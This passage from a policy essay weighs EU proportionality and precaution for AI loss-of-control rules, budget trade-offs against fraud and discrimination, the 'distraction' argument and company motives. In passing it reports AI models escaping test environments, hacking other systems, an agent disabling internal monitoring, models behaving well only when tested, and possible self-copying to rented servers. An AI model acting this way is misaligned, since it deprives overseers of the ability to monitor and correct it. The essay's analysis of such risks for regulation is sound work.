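To be proportionate, a measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive. ACA-Europe's glossary entry *Proportionality* specifies that, to meet the last condition, the benefit of achieving the aim must exceed the harm the measure causes. The European Commission's *Practical guide* to assessing proportionality sets out the steps in more detail for national governments planning technical rules that might restrict trade. The same principle binds the EU.

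- For suitability, the government must identify a risk, support it with evidence of how probable and how serious the harm is, and explain how the measure would reduce it. It must also be consistent, so it can't regulate one source of a danger and ignore another that is just as dangerous.
- For necessity, it must explain why existing laws are not enough and why no milder measure would work as well. It has to examine plausible alternatives but not every conceivable one.
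- For the final step, which the Court takes only in some cases, it must weigh the importance of the aim against the burden. A heavier restriction needs a more important aim.

Courts apply this test to one measure at a time. A company challenging a duty to test for loss of control could not win just by showing that the EU does too little about hiring software. It might argue that the EU's approach is inconsistent, but the Commission could answer that other laws already cover hiring.

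The AI Act builds in proportionality by imposing heavier duties as the risk increases. The Code of Practice applies this principle to the most capable models. Samwald and colleagues base the principle on Article 56 of the Act and conclude that the degree of scrutiny, including the detail of a company's paperwork, should match the risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had set out the three-part test in full and added that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". It also suggested conditional rules, which require a company to add particular safeguards if its model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. Such rules place little burden on companies until testers find that capability, so they are easier to justify when nobody knows how large the risk is. But they depend on testers being able to detect the capability.

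### A duty to test and a ban

A duty to test for loss of control would probably meet the legal requirement of proportionality. Public safety is a legitimate aim, and testing can reveal whether a model evades monitoring. The duty is most open to challenge on suitability, because under the European Commission's guide a measure may be unsuitable if its demonstrable effect on the risk is minimal. Testing could do little to reduce the risk if models recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

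Voluntary testing is the obvious milder alternative. Several companies tested their models before any law required it, but a company that tests voluntarily can stop when competition increases, or withhold a bad result. Whether the duty is necessary also depends on how many companies it covers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code said they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest it. The duty would be much harder to justify if it covered hundreds of unremarkable models.

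The burden is moderate. Testing costs money and may delay a release, but a company can still sell its model unless it finds an unacceptable risk. It doesn't have to repeat assessments that are still valid, and the Code envisages simpler ways for small companies to comply.

Case C-616/17, a judgment on pesticides, offers some support by analogy for a duty to test AI models. The Court held that the precautionary principle requires lawmakers to create a framework that gives authorities enough information to assess the risks. *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the case, criticises the Court for not really applying this standard to the regulation before it. Even so, the standard fits a testing duty well, because without such a duty the AI Office would know little about a new model.

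A ban on superintelligence is a harder case. American courts would not apply the EU's test to Sanders and Casar's bill, but the test would apply if the EU passed the same ban. An EU ban could not stop a company from building a superintelligence in California or Shenzhen, and a system that escaped there could reach European computers. The ban would therefore be far more suitable as part of an international agreement than on its own.

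Opponents of a ban would argue that it is unnecessary because licences or limits on particular capabilities could be used instead. Supporters would reply that these measures are no help if the first superintelligence is uncontrollable, because nobody would get a second attempt. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is compatible with both positions, since it accepts that a total ban may be disproportionate to a potential risk in some cases and the only possible response in others.

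The final step would probably decide the matter. A ban would restrict scientific research and the freedom to run a business, both of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Article 52 of the Charter, quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures*, allows such limits only if they are necessary, serve a genuine public interest and respect the essence of the right. A ban would also give up any benefits a superintelligence might have brought, for example in medicine. A court would have to weigh these losses against a disaster whose probability nobody can measure. The bill's temporary pause would be easier to defend than its permanent ban, because regulators could end it once they had rules in place.

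### Precaution and imagined dangers

The precautionary principle is the main legal basis for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but this version does not oblige anyone to act.

Other versions of the precautionary principle are stronger. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes the Wingspread Statement, drawn up by a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. The statement dropped the condition that the harm be serious and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under that version, an AI company might have to show that a model was safe before training it.

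The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle is more moderate. Before acting, authorities need a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that gives "reasonable grounds for concern". They must then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of both action and inaction, and review any measure as the science develops. Funding research can be a precautionary measure, and in some cases the right response is to do nothing. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* notes that authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but only case by case. The Code of Practice shifts part of that burden to companies, which must justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable.

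Critics object that the precautionary principle would justify measures against any imaginable danger, because an advocate can always describe a harm so large that even a minute probability seems to warrant action. Precaution can also support either restricting a model or allowing it. A more capable model might escape, but it might also help to develop a vaccine, and a regulator who is uncertain about both can't use that uncertainty to decide which mistake would be worse.

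The usual reply is to set a plausibility threshold, a minimum of evidence below which precaution doesn't apply. A European court relied on one when Pfizer challenged the EU's 1998 ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer produced and that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU had banned it because bacteria might become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to humans. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern, and thought a full risk assessment impossible without more data.

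Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court did not require conclusive evidence, but ruled out measures based on "mere conjecture". The court upheld the ban because several studies supported a link, although none was definitive. The EU could depart from its committee's opinion if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

Researchers have observed parts of the mechanism by which humans could lose control of AI, in staged tests and in the incidents of 2026, but not the final harm. The evidence against the feed additive virginiamycin in Pfizer's case was incomplete in the same way, but it was stronger in that antibiotic resistance was already a worldwide problem, while no AI system is known to have escaped permanently. The risk of losing control is probably more than conjecture, which is enough to justify a duty to test. It is much less clear that the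 same evidence would support a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict far more than a ban on one feed additive.

EU institutions have not settled on how much evidence is needed to justify precautionary regulation. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 laws and decisions, and found that lawmakers applied the precautionary principle inconsistently, while courts were more careful to require plausible evidence. Authorities tended to accept weaker evidence when the threat to human health was severe. For example, the EU banned exports of British beef over "mad cow disease" without direct evidence that the disease had spread to people. But the Court rejected Dutch restrictions on breakfast cereals with added vitamins because the government had not shown a real threat to health. Syngenta, a pesticide maker with an interest in how strictly the EU applies the principle, funded the study.

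Requiring less evidence as the possible harm rises favours action on loss of control. But it also revives the critics' objection, since whoever imagines the worst disaster then needs the least evidence. This approach therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however severe the possible harm, such as some demonstration that the mechanism could work.

### Dividing money between two dangers

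Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. All the figures in this example are invented. The first programme prevents 2% of the $10 billion that people lose to fraud every year. The second cuts by 5% the yearly chance, p, that a loss of control causes a trillion-dollar disaster. If p is 1%, for instance, the programme lowers it to 0.95%. The expected yearly benefits are:

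fraud programme = 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

loss-of-control programme = 0.05 × p × $1 trillion = p × $50 billion

The two programmes are worth the same when p is 0.4%. The loss-of-control programme is worth $50 million a year if p is 0.1% and $500 million a year if p is 1%.

The ranking depends just as much on how well the programmes work. The table gives the value of p above which the loss-of-control programme is the better choice.

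| | Fraud programme prevents 2% of losses | Fraud programme prevents 0.5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Other programme cuts the chance of disaster by 5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Other programme cuts the chance of disaster by 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

People who argue about priorities mostly argue about how likely loss of control is. But if nobody knows how to reduce that probability, even a high one doesn't justify funding a programme that doesn't work. Officials can evaluate a fraud programme by comparing losses before and after it starts, but they could run a loss-of-control programme for ten years without a disaster and still not know whether it had made a difference.

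The programme that ranks first shouldn't automatically get the whole budget either, because returns usually diminish. Suppose p is 0.5%, so that the first unit of spending on loss of control is worth $250 million and the first unit on fraud $200 million. If each further unit on the same problem achieves half as much as the one before, four units spent on loss of control are worth about $469 million. Two units on each problem are worth $675 million, so an equal split is best even though loss of control ranks first. Some spending, such as making banks' computer systems more resilient, also helps with both problems.

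Expected values leave out who bears the harm. If the $10 billion in fraud losses falls on 100,000 people, each loses $100,000, perhaps their life savings. A trillion-dollar loss spread evenly over 330 million people would be about $3,000 each. On those assumptions, preventing a dollar of fraud losses may be worth more than preventing a dollar of disaster losses. The opposite is true if the disaster kills people or destroys institutions that nobody can rebuild, because a dollar figure then badly understates the harm.

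Discrimination fits the calculation even less well. An applicant rejected because of race has suffered a wrong as well as a loss of wages, and the law doesn't let an employer discriminate whenever the savings are large enough. A government may therefore owe people some protection against discrimination whatever the result of the calculation, though it still has to decide how many investigators to hire.

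### Describing the evidence accurately

A government could divide its budget well between risks and still mislead people about the evidence for them. The Code of Practice lists both loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks as risks that every provider of the most capable models must assess. This is reasonable as a list of duties, but a reader could take it to mean that the two risks are equally well established. Criminals and governments regularly carry out cyberattacks, while a permanent loss of control has never happened. The Code acknowledges, in its recital on precaution, that the data on some systemic risks don't yet permit a complete assessment, but it doesn't specify which risks.

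An accurate official statement might read: "AI models have left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. People regained control each time. Experts disagree about whether more capable models could escape permanently." Shortening this to "AI is already out of control" would be misleading because it equates contained incidents with the catastrophe. "There is no evidence of loss of control" would also be misleading, because the contained incidents are evidence even though no catastrophe has occurred.

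Officials can misdescribe present harms too, for example by blaming AI for every fraud complaint that mentions it.

### Advice to regulators with limited resources

Uuk and colleagues accept that a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. They advise regulators to set priorities by how severe and plausible a risk is and whether feasible safeguards exist. They find only weak evidence for loss of control but think the harm could be irreversible, so they recommend steady investment in learning more about the risk, including through more realistic tests, independent evaluators and systems for reporting incidents.

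The invented programmes show why information can be worth paying for. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.55%, so the loss-of-control programme has an expected value of $275 million and a government that had to choose now would fund it. If research could first reveal the true figure, the government would choose the fraud programme in one case and the loss-of-control programme in the other. The expected value would then be:

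0.5 × $200 million + 0.5 × $500 million = $350 million

The research would be worth up to $75 million a year, even though it would not directly prevent any harm. Real research would be worth less because it would be less decisive.

Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against "diverting resources from risks with stronger evidentiary foundations". If officials overestimate the risk of losing control, they may neglect more immediate and measurable harms, and if they underestimate it, safeguards may fall behind the technology. The warning is a sensible guard against panic, but it can't be a general rule for budgets, because with a fixed number of staff, any work on loss of control takes time from something else. Regulators also have to compare more than the strength of the evidence. A well-documented harm that is small or hard to prevent may deserve less money than a poorly documented one.

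They partly avoid this conflict by pointing out that some tests serve several purposes. For instance, testing how well a model persuades people is useful for studying both loss of control and deliberate misuse by criminals.

### Whether different risks need different standards of evidence

Uuk and colleagues make a more controversial recommendation in their summary, that regulators should adjust the evidence they expect to the structure of the risk and not treat a uniform threshold as neutral. They think loss of control may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. They hardly argue for this recommendation in the rest of the paper.

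This is partly right. A regulator that acted only on past cases would always prioritise frequent harms with countable victims, and would never act against a disaster that could happen only once. Engineers can estimate the probability of a nuclear meltdown before one happens by studying how pumps and valves fail and working out which combinations of failures would be dangerous.

A failure to find evidence is more reassuring for some risks than for others, because some are easier to detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test never gives a false alarm. If the test would catch the tendency 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch the tendency only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. A regulator should be less reassured by the second result, but this requires no special standard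 for loss of control, because the same rule of probability gives both answers.

Regulators would misapply the recommendation if they read it as permission to accept weaker reasoning. A complicated causal structure makes a danger harder to demonstrate, but it can also make the danger less likely, because more things have to go wrong. Severity is a better reason than complexity to act on a low probability. If complexity alone lowered the standard, anyone could lower it by telling an elaborate enough story, which plausibility thresholds were supposed to prevent.

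A sounder approach would accept different kinds of evidence but hold them all to the same standard of quality. For loss of control, regulators could rely on near misses, simulations and tests of the separate steps that could lead to it, and state in advance which results would make them less worried. They could also require more evidence for stricter measures, such as a ban, than for a reporting duty.

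Discrimination, too, is often hard to trace. If regulators may rely on indirect evidence that a model could escape control, they should also accept paired applications and statistical tests as grounds for investigating a hiring tool before any applicant can prove discrimination.

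## The argument that loss of control distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that attention to loss of control leaves present harms, such as discrimination and fraud, with less money, less attention or weaker rules than they would otherwise have had. This is a stronger claim than that governments spend too much on loss of control, since the money might otherwise have gone to roads. Many critics add that AI companies encourage the distraction because it suits them. That is a separate claim, since companies could benefit from a distraction they didn't plan, or try to create one and fail.

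### Who makes the argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees the story of AI as an existential threat as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, complained that the story "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

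In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard's examples include data centres and military AI, so strict rules on hiring software would not address the complaint.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention and resources for dealing with AI are limited.
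2. Loss of control takes a share of them.
3. Without the concern about loss of control, that share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve the share more.

If all four premises are true, concern about loss of control takes something that present harms should receive. Critics often defend the fourth premise at length but assume the third without argument.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently, by listing four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

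| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as the money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Partly, but academics and civil society also take part | Their existing wealth and power are a likelier cause | It could |
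| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | No, since Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes | No, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | In principle |

Uuk and co-authors conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on extreme risks.

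Their questions about causes are good, but some of their political evidence is out of date. They cite Newsom's veto and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Newsom has since signed SB 53, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Politicians no longer leave future dangers out of legislation, but whether they have neglected present harms as a result is a separate question.

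### What would happen to the money otherwise

Work on loss of control clearly takes some resources. Companies write risk assessments, officials read them, and senators investigate escapes. It is harder to work out what those people would otherwise be doing.

Suppose an agency assigns 20 staff to loss of control. If it dropped the subject, perhaps five would move to discrimination and ten to cybersecurity, while the government cut the other five posts. Work on loss of control would then be taking five people away from discrimination, not 20. But if parliament had created the 20 posts only because it was alarmed about loss of control, the work on discrimination might have lost nobody.

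The history of Britain's AI Safety Institute is consistent with both views. The government created the institute out of concern about the most capable models. It at first studied bias as well, but that work ended when the government narrowed its remit.

Skills also limit how easily money or staff can move between work on loss of control and work on present harms. A researcher who tests whether models deceive their developers might help to test hiring software, but would need training before investigating an employer. A legislative committee can switch more easily, because it can use the same afternoon to question either OpenAI about an escape or Workday about its screening tool. We should therefore expect the two concerns to compete more for legislators' time than for specialists' work.

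A private donor who gives money to prevent human extinction might otherwise have given it to pandemic research rather than to a legal fund for rejected job applicants. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, found that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Groups that work on present harms and groups that work on extinction share that amount. They may well compete for the same donors, but both would gain far more from a slightly larger share of AI funding than from taking each other's money.

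Some work addresses both present harms and existential dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can worsen existential dangers, including those from sources other than AI. On that view, spending on present harms also provides some protection against catastrophe. The overlap is incomplete, however, and Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against an existential threat.

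Lazar and colleagues offered even people who mainly fear future harms a reason to put present ones first. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the risks of current AI. An agency that has learned to obtain records from reluctant companies in discrimination cases would be better prepared to investigate an escaped model. But that experience wouldn't teach it how to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests.

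### Experiments on public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the best-known test of the distraction argument, examined public opinion in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

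One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included every measure.

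If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the change in the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

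| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
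| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one from each category. It was probably due to chance, or at least fragile.

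Participants in every group, including those who had read a few frightening headlines, also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

The paper's title nevertheless overstates the result, which is that the study found no consistent evidence of distraction. Separate ratings are also a weak test, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. Asking people to divide 100 points between the risks would have been closer to the choice critics have in mind. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage, which the control group had seen too.

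In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested how willing people were to act on different AI harms. In an earlier proposal for experiments of this kind, on the funding site Manifund, the Lab explained that the question matters because majorities worry about AI and support stronger regulation, but few people join campaigns. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about various harms, then scored each harm by how far it moved them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who acted. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

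This makes it hard to believe that the public is too absorbed by extinction to care about anything else. But it also suggests a version of the distraction argument that Hoes and Gilardi did not test. A campaign that uses five minutes on television to talk about extinction may recruit fewer supporters than one that talks about jobs. Fewer supporters would also mean less backing for rules on loss of control, if the people drawn in by concern about jobs would have supported those rules too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as disruption to employment and mental health, to build support for regulation. None of this shows which danger is greater, since people may act on a problem because it is close to home or easy to picture.

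### From public opinion to budgets

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, distinguishes distraction among ordinary people from distraction among those who draft bills or assign inspectors. It treats the findings of Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but as leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

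Those agendas could have this effect even if voters remained just as worried about bias. A minister might invite AI safety researchers to a summit and have no seats left for anti-discrimination groups. A committee chair might schedule a hearing on escaped models and leave too little time to pass a bill on hiring software.

Legislators might instead ignore extinction because few voters care about it, or pass a broad AI law that covers both extinction risk and present harms because an alarming incident made it politically possible. Surveys of officials give more direct evidence of what decision-makers think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* covers such surveys from 2022 and 2023, but survey answers don't show how officials spend a budget.

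Calendars, staffing records and minutes would be better evidence. If an agency had moved six people from discrimination work to frontier models in the month after the Hugging Face incident, and hiring discrimination cases had then slowed, critics would have a strong example. Researchers could also compare governments that took up loss of control with similar ones that didn't.

### Whether loss of control displaced the delayed rules

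The retreat from rules on discrimination allows a rough comparison of this kind. If attention to loss of control had displaced attention to discrimination, the retreat should have been greatest where lawmakers did the most about loss of control.

American states show no sign of a straightforward trade-off between regulating catastrophic risks and regulating present harms. California and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models and also have newer rules on AI in employment. Colorado repealed its law on AI discrimination without having passed a comparable law on frontier models. This is probably because some states are more willing than others to regulate AI, which would hide a small amount of displacement. A legislature might have passed an even stronger employment law if it had not also been working on catastrophic risks.

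Colorado's retreat had more obvious causes than distraction, including xAI's lawsuit and worry about overregulation. The Trump administration has opposed both disparate-impact rules and state laws on frontier models, so concern about frontier models did not distract it from regulating disparate impact.

The timing in Europe looks more suspicious, because lawmakers postponed the duties on AI used in hiring and credit but not those on AI models. They blamed delays in technical standards. Separate standards bodies were writing these, so the Commission could not have solved the problem just by reassigning the people who drafted the Code of Practice. It might have done more to speed up the standards or publish guidance if it had not also been overseeing the Code, but nobody has produced records that show whether it would have.

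The Code's removal of discrimination from its compulsory list is a better European example for critics, but its drafters did not claim that addressing loss of control required this. Britain's decision about its institute more clearly replaced one priority with another, though the new focus was mostly on security and crime.

The third premise therefore holds only in some cases. To show that concern about loss of control displaced a particular rule, critics need evidence about that rule, and for the largest setbacks the available evidence mostly points to other causes.

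### The claim about motive

Critics argue that warnings about future AI could benefit the companies that build it. Saying that a product might destroy the world makes it sound very powerful, which may impress investors. Rules about future dangers may cost these companies less than rules about present ones. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies also use the warnings to look safety-conscious while escaping pressure over harms they already cause.

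Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, traces part of this criticism to the term "criti-hype". The scholar Lee Vinsel coined it in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. Bender and Hanna take this view in their book *The AI Con* (2025). As Phillips summarises it, they consider AI an elaborate form of autocomplete and regard talk of existential risk as a scam.

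Nature's editors made a related complaint in a 2023 editorial, arguing that the doomsday story encourages nations to race for AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

Lazar and colleagues were concerned about market power. They thought the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power". Compliance costs can have this effect. A $5 million audit costs 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. But the danger depends on the law. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, so it does little to protect them from smaller competitors. A licensing system that approved today's leaders and made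 newcomers wait for years would protect the leaders much more.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. No company did so in 2023.

### The appeals of September 2026

Three years later, the heads of the largest laboratories moved partly towards that position. The immediate cause was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and denied that the fear inside the companies was a marketing stunt.

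*The men building AI want us to fear it* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. It proposed international cooperation on rules and independent auditors to check companies' safety standards, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Amodei wanted progress to slow, not stop, and expected it would "still seem fast".

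Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that four laboratories that rarely agree had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Lennard found the timing of the appeals suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the appeals also followed a summer of escapes and a prominent resignation, so the timing fits the executives' explanation too.

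The theory that the executives were trying to attract investment fits the evidence less well. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell amid the warnings, and Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that OpenAI moved its stock market listing to 2027 at around the same time. Companies may still hope for a long-term gain, and OpenAI could have had other reasons for waiting. Lennard also points out that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

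A slowdown could also serve the leading companies, because if every laboratory slowed down together, today's leaders would keep their positions and could spend less on competing. Competition authorities would normally worry about an agreement among competitors to hold back their products for that reason. A slowdown might still be the right policy if the danger is real, but a government should then set the terms itself and apply them to newcomers and leaders alike.

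A company gives up very little by endorsing an essay. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. The companies' behavior when legislators proposed binding rules is a better guide to what they want.

### What the companies did about state bills

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI later opposed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for weakening it.

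The companies have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund, opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

Most of the large companies tried to stop or weaken the regulation, which counts against the claim that the industry invented loss of control to obtain regulation that would protect it. Thorstad's version, in which a company gains from sounding responsible as long as nobody turns its warnings into law, fits the record better. The record also shows that the companies don't all follow a single plan.

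Musk's conduct comes closest to what critics describe. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown five months after xAI had helped to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Someone can sincerely fear superintelligence and also dislike that law, but a rejected job applicant in Colorado has good reason to notice that Musk wanted the government to act on superintelligence rather than discrimination. However, xAI weakened the applicant's protection through a lawsuit, which it could have filed even if nobody feared extinction.

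OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 in August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack and before the executives' appeals. It asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law.

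The request would have closed part of the gap that the hack exposed, and it would have bound OpenAI itself. But the company proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would leave out an agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, which the company reported in October, because no third party was involved. It would probably also leave out a model that copied itself to rented servers without stealing anything.

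A company that expects tougher legislation has an incentive to propose a milder version first. Newsom's order the following month went further. OpenAI may have wanted to improve the law, to limit how much the state would change it, or both.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

Phillips replied to the critics in an article first published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Phillips points out that the fable of the boy who cried wolf includes a real wolf. False alarms make people slower to respond to a real danger, so people should respond to a history of hype by examining the evidence more carefully. Samrat X and Sharma similarly argue that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also be extremely dangerous.

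Phillips adds that many of those who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers with no obvious financial interest. This is a good point, though some of the examples support it better than others. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned about risks to banks' infrastructure. His warning is evidence that AI can cause large-scale damage, but it doesn't show that people could permanently lose control of it.

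A motive does affect how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious, and that an executive would issue a warning with a probability of 80% if it were serious and 40% if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance at:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

If the executive was equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was serious, the chance that it is serious stays at 10%. A purely self-interested warning is therefore not evidence either way. A warning would count against the danger only if it were more likely when the danger was not serious.

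Most of the evidence on loss of control doesn't depend on the word of executives like Altman and Amodei. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a British government institute recorded its own incident with Anthropic's model.

Coxon's testimony is harder to dismiss as salesmanship than Amodei's because Coxon gave up a job to deliver it. Coxon is therefore more likely to be sincere, but could still be wrong about the probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate.

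Companies can also have a motive for making the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta later refused to sign the Code of Practice, which would have committed it to assess loss of control in its most capable models. A company's interest in a claim is not enough to refute it, whether the claim is the distraction argument or a warning about loss of control. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, so a regulator has at least as much reason to be suspicious of a company's reassurances as of its warnings.

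A company's motives matter more when a regulator decides whether to rely on its account of the risks. California and the EU let companies choose many of their own risk thresholds, and OpenAI has now proposed its own definition of a serious incident. With independent testers and access to incident logs, officials could check whether a company was exaggerating a danger or hiding one. The same tests and logs could also help them find out whether a model treats job applicants unfairly.

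## The argument that AI should be regulated as an ordinary technology

Some opponents of special rules for frontier models argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that governments can manage it with the same kinds of engineering, law and institutions. This argument doesn't rely on claims about distraction or motives.

The fullest version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean AI is mundane or predictable.

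### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

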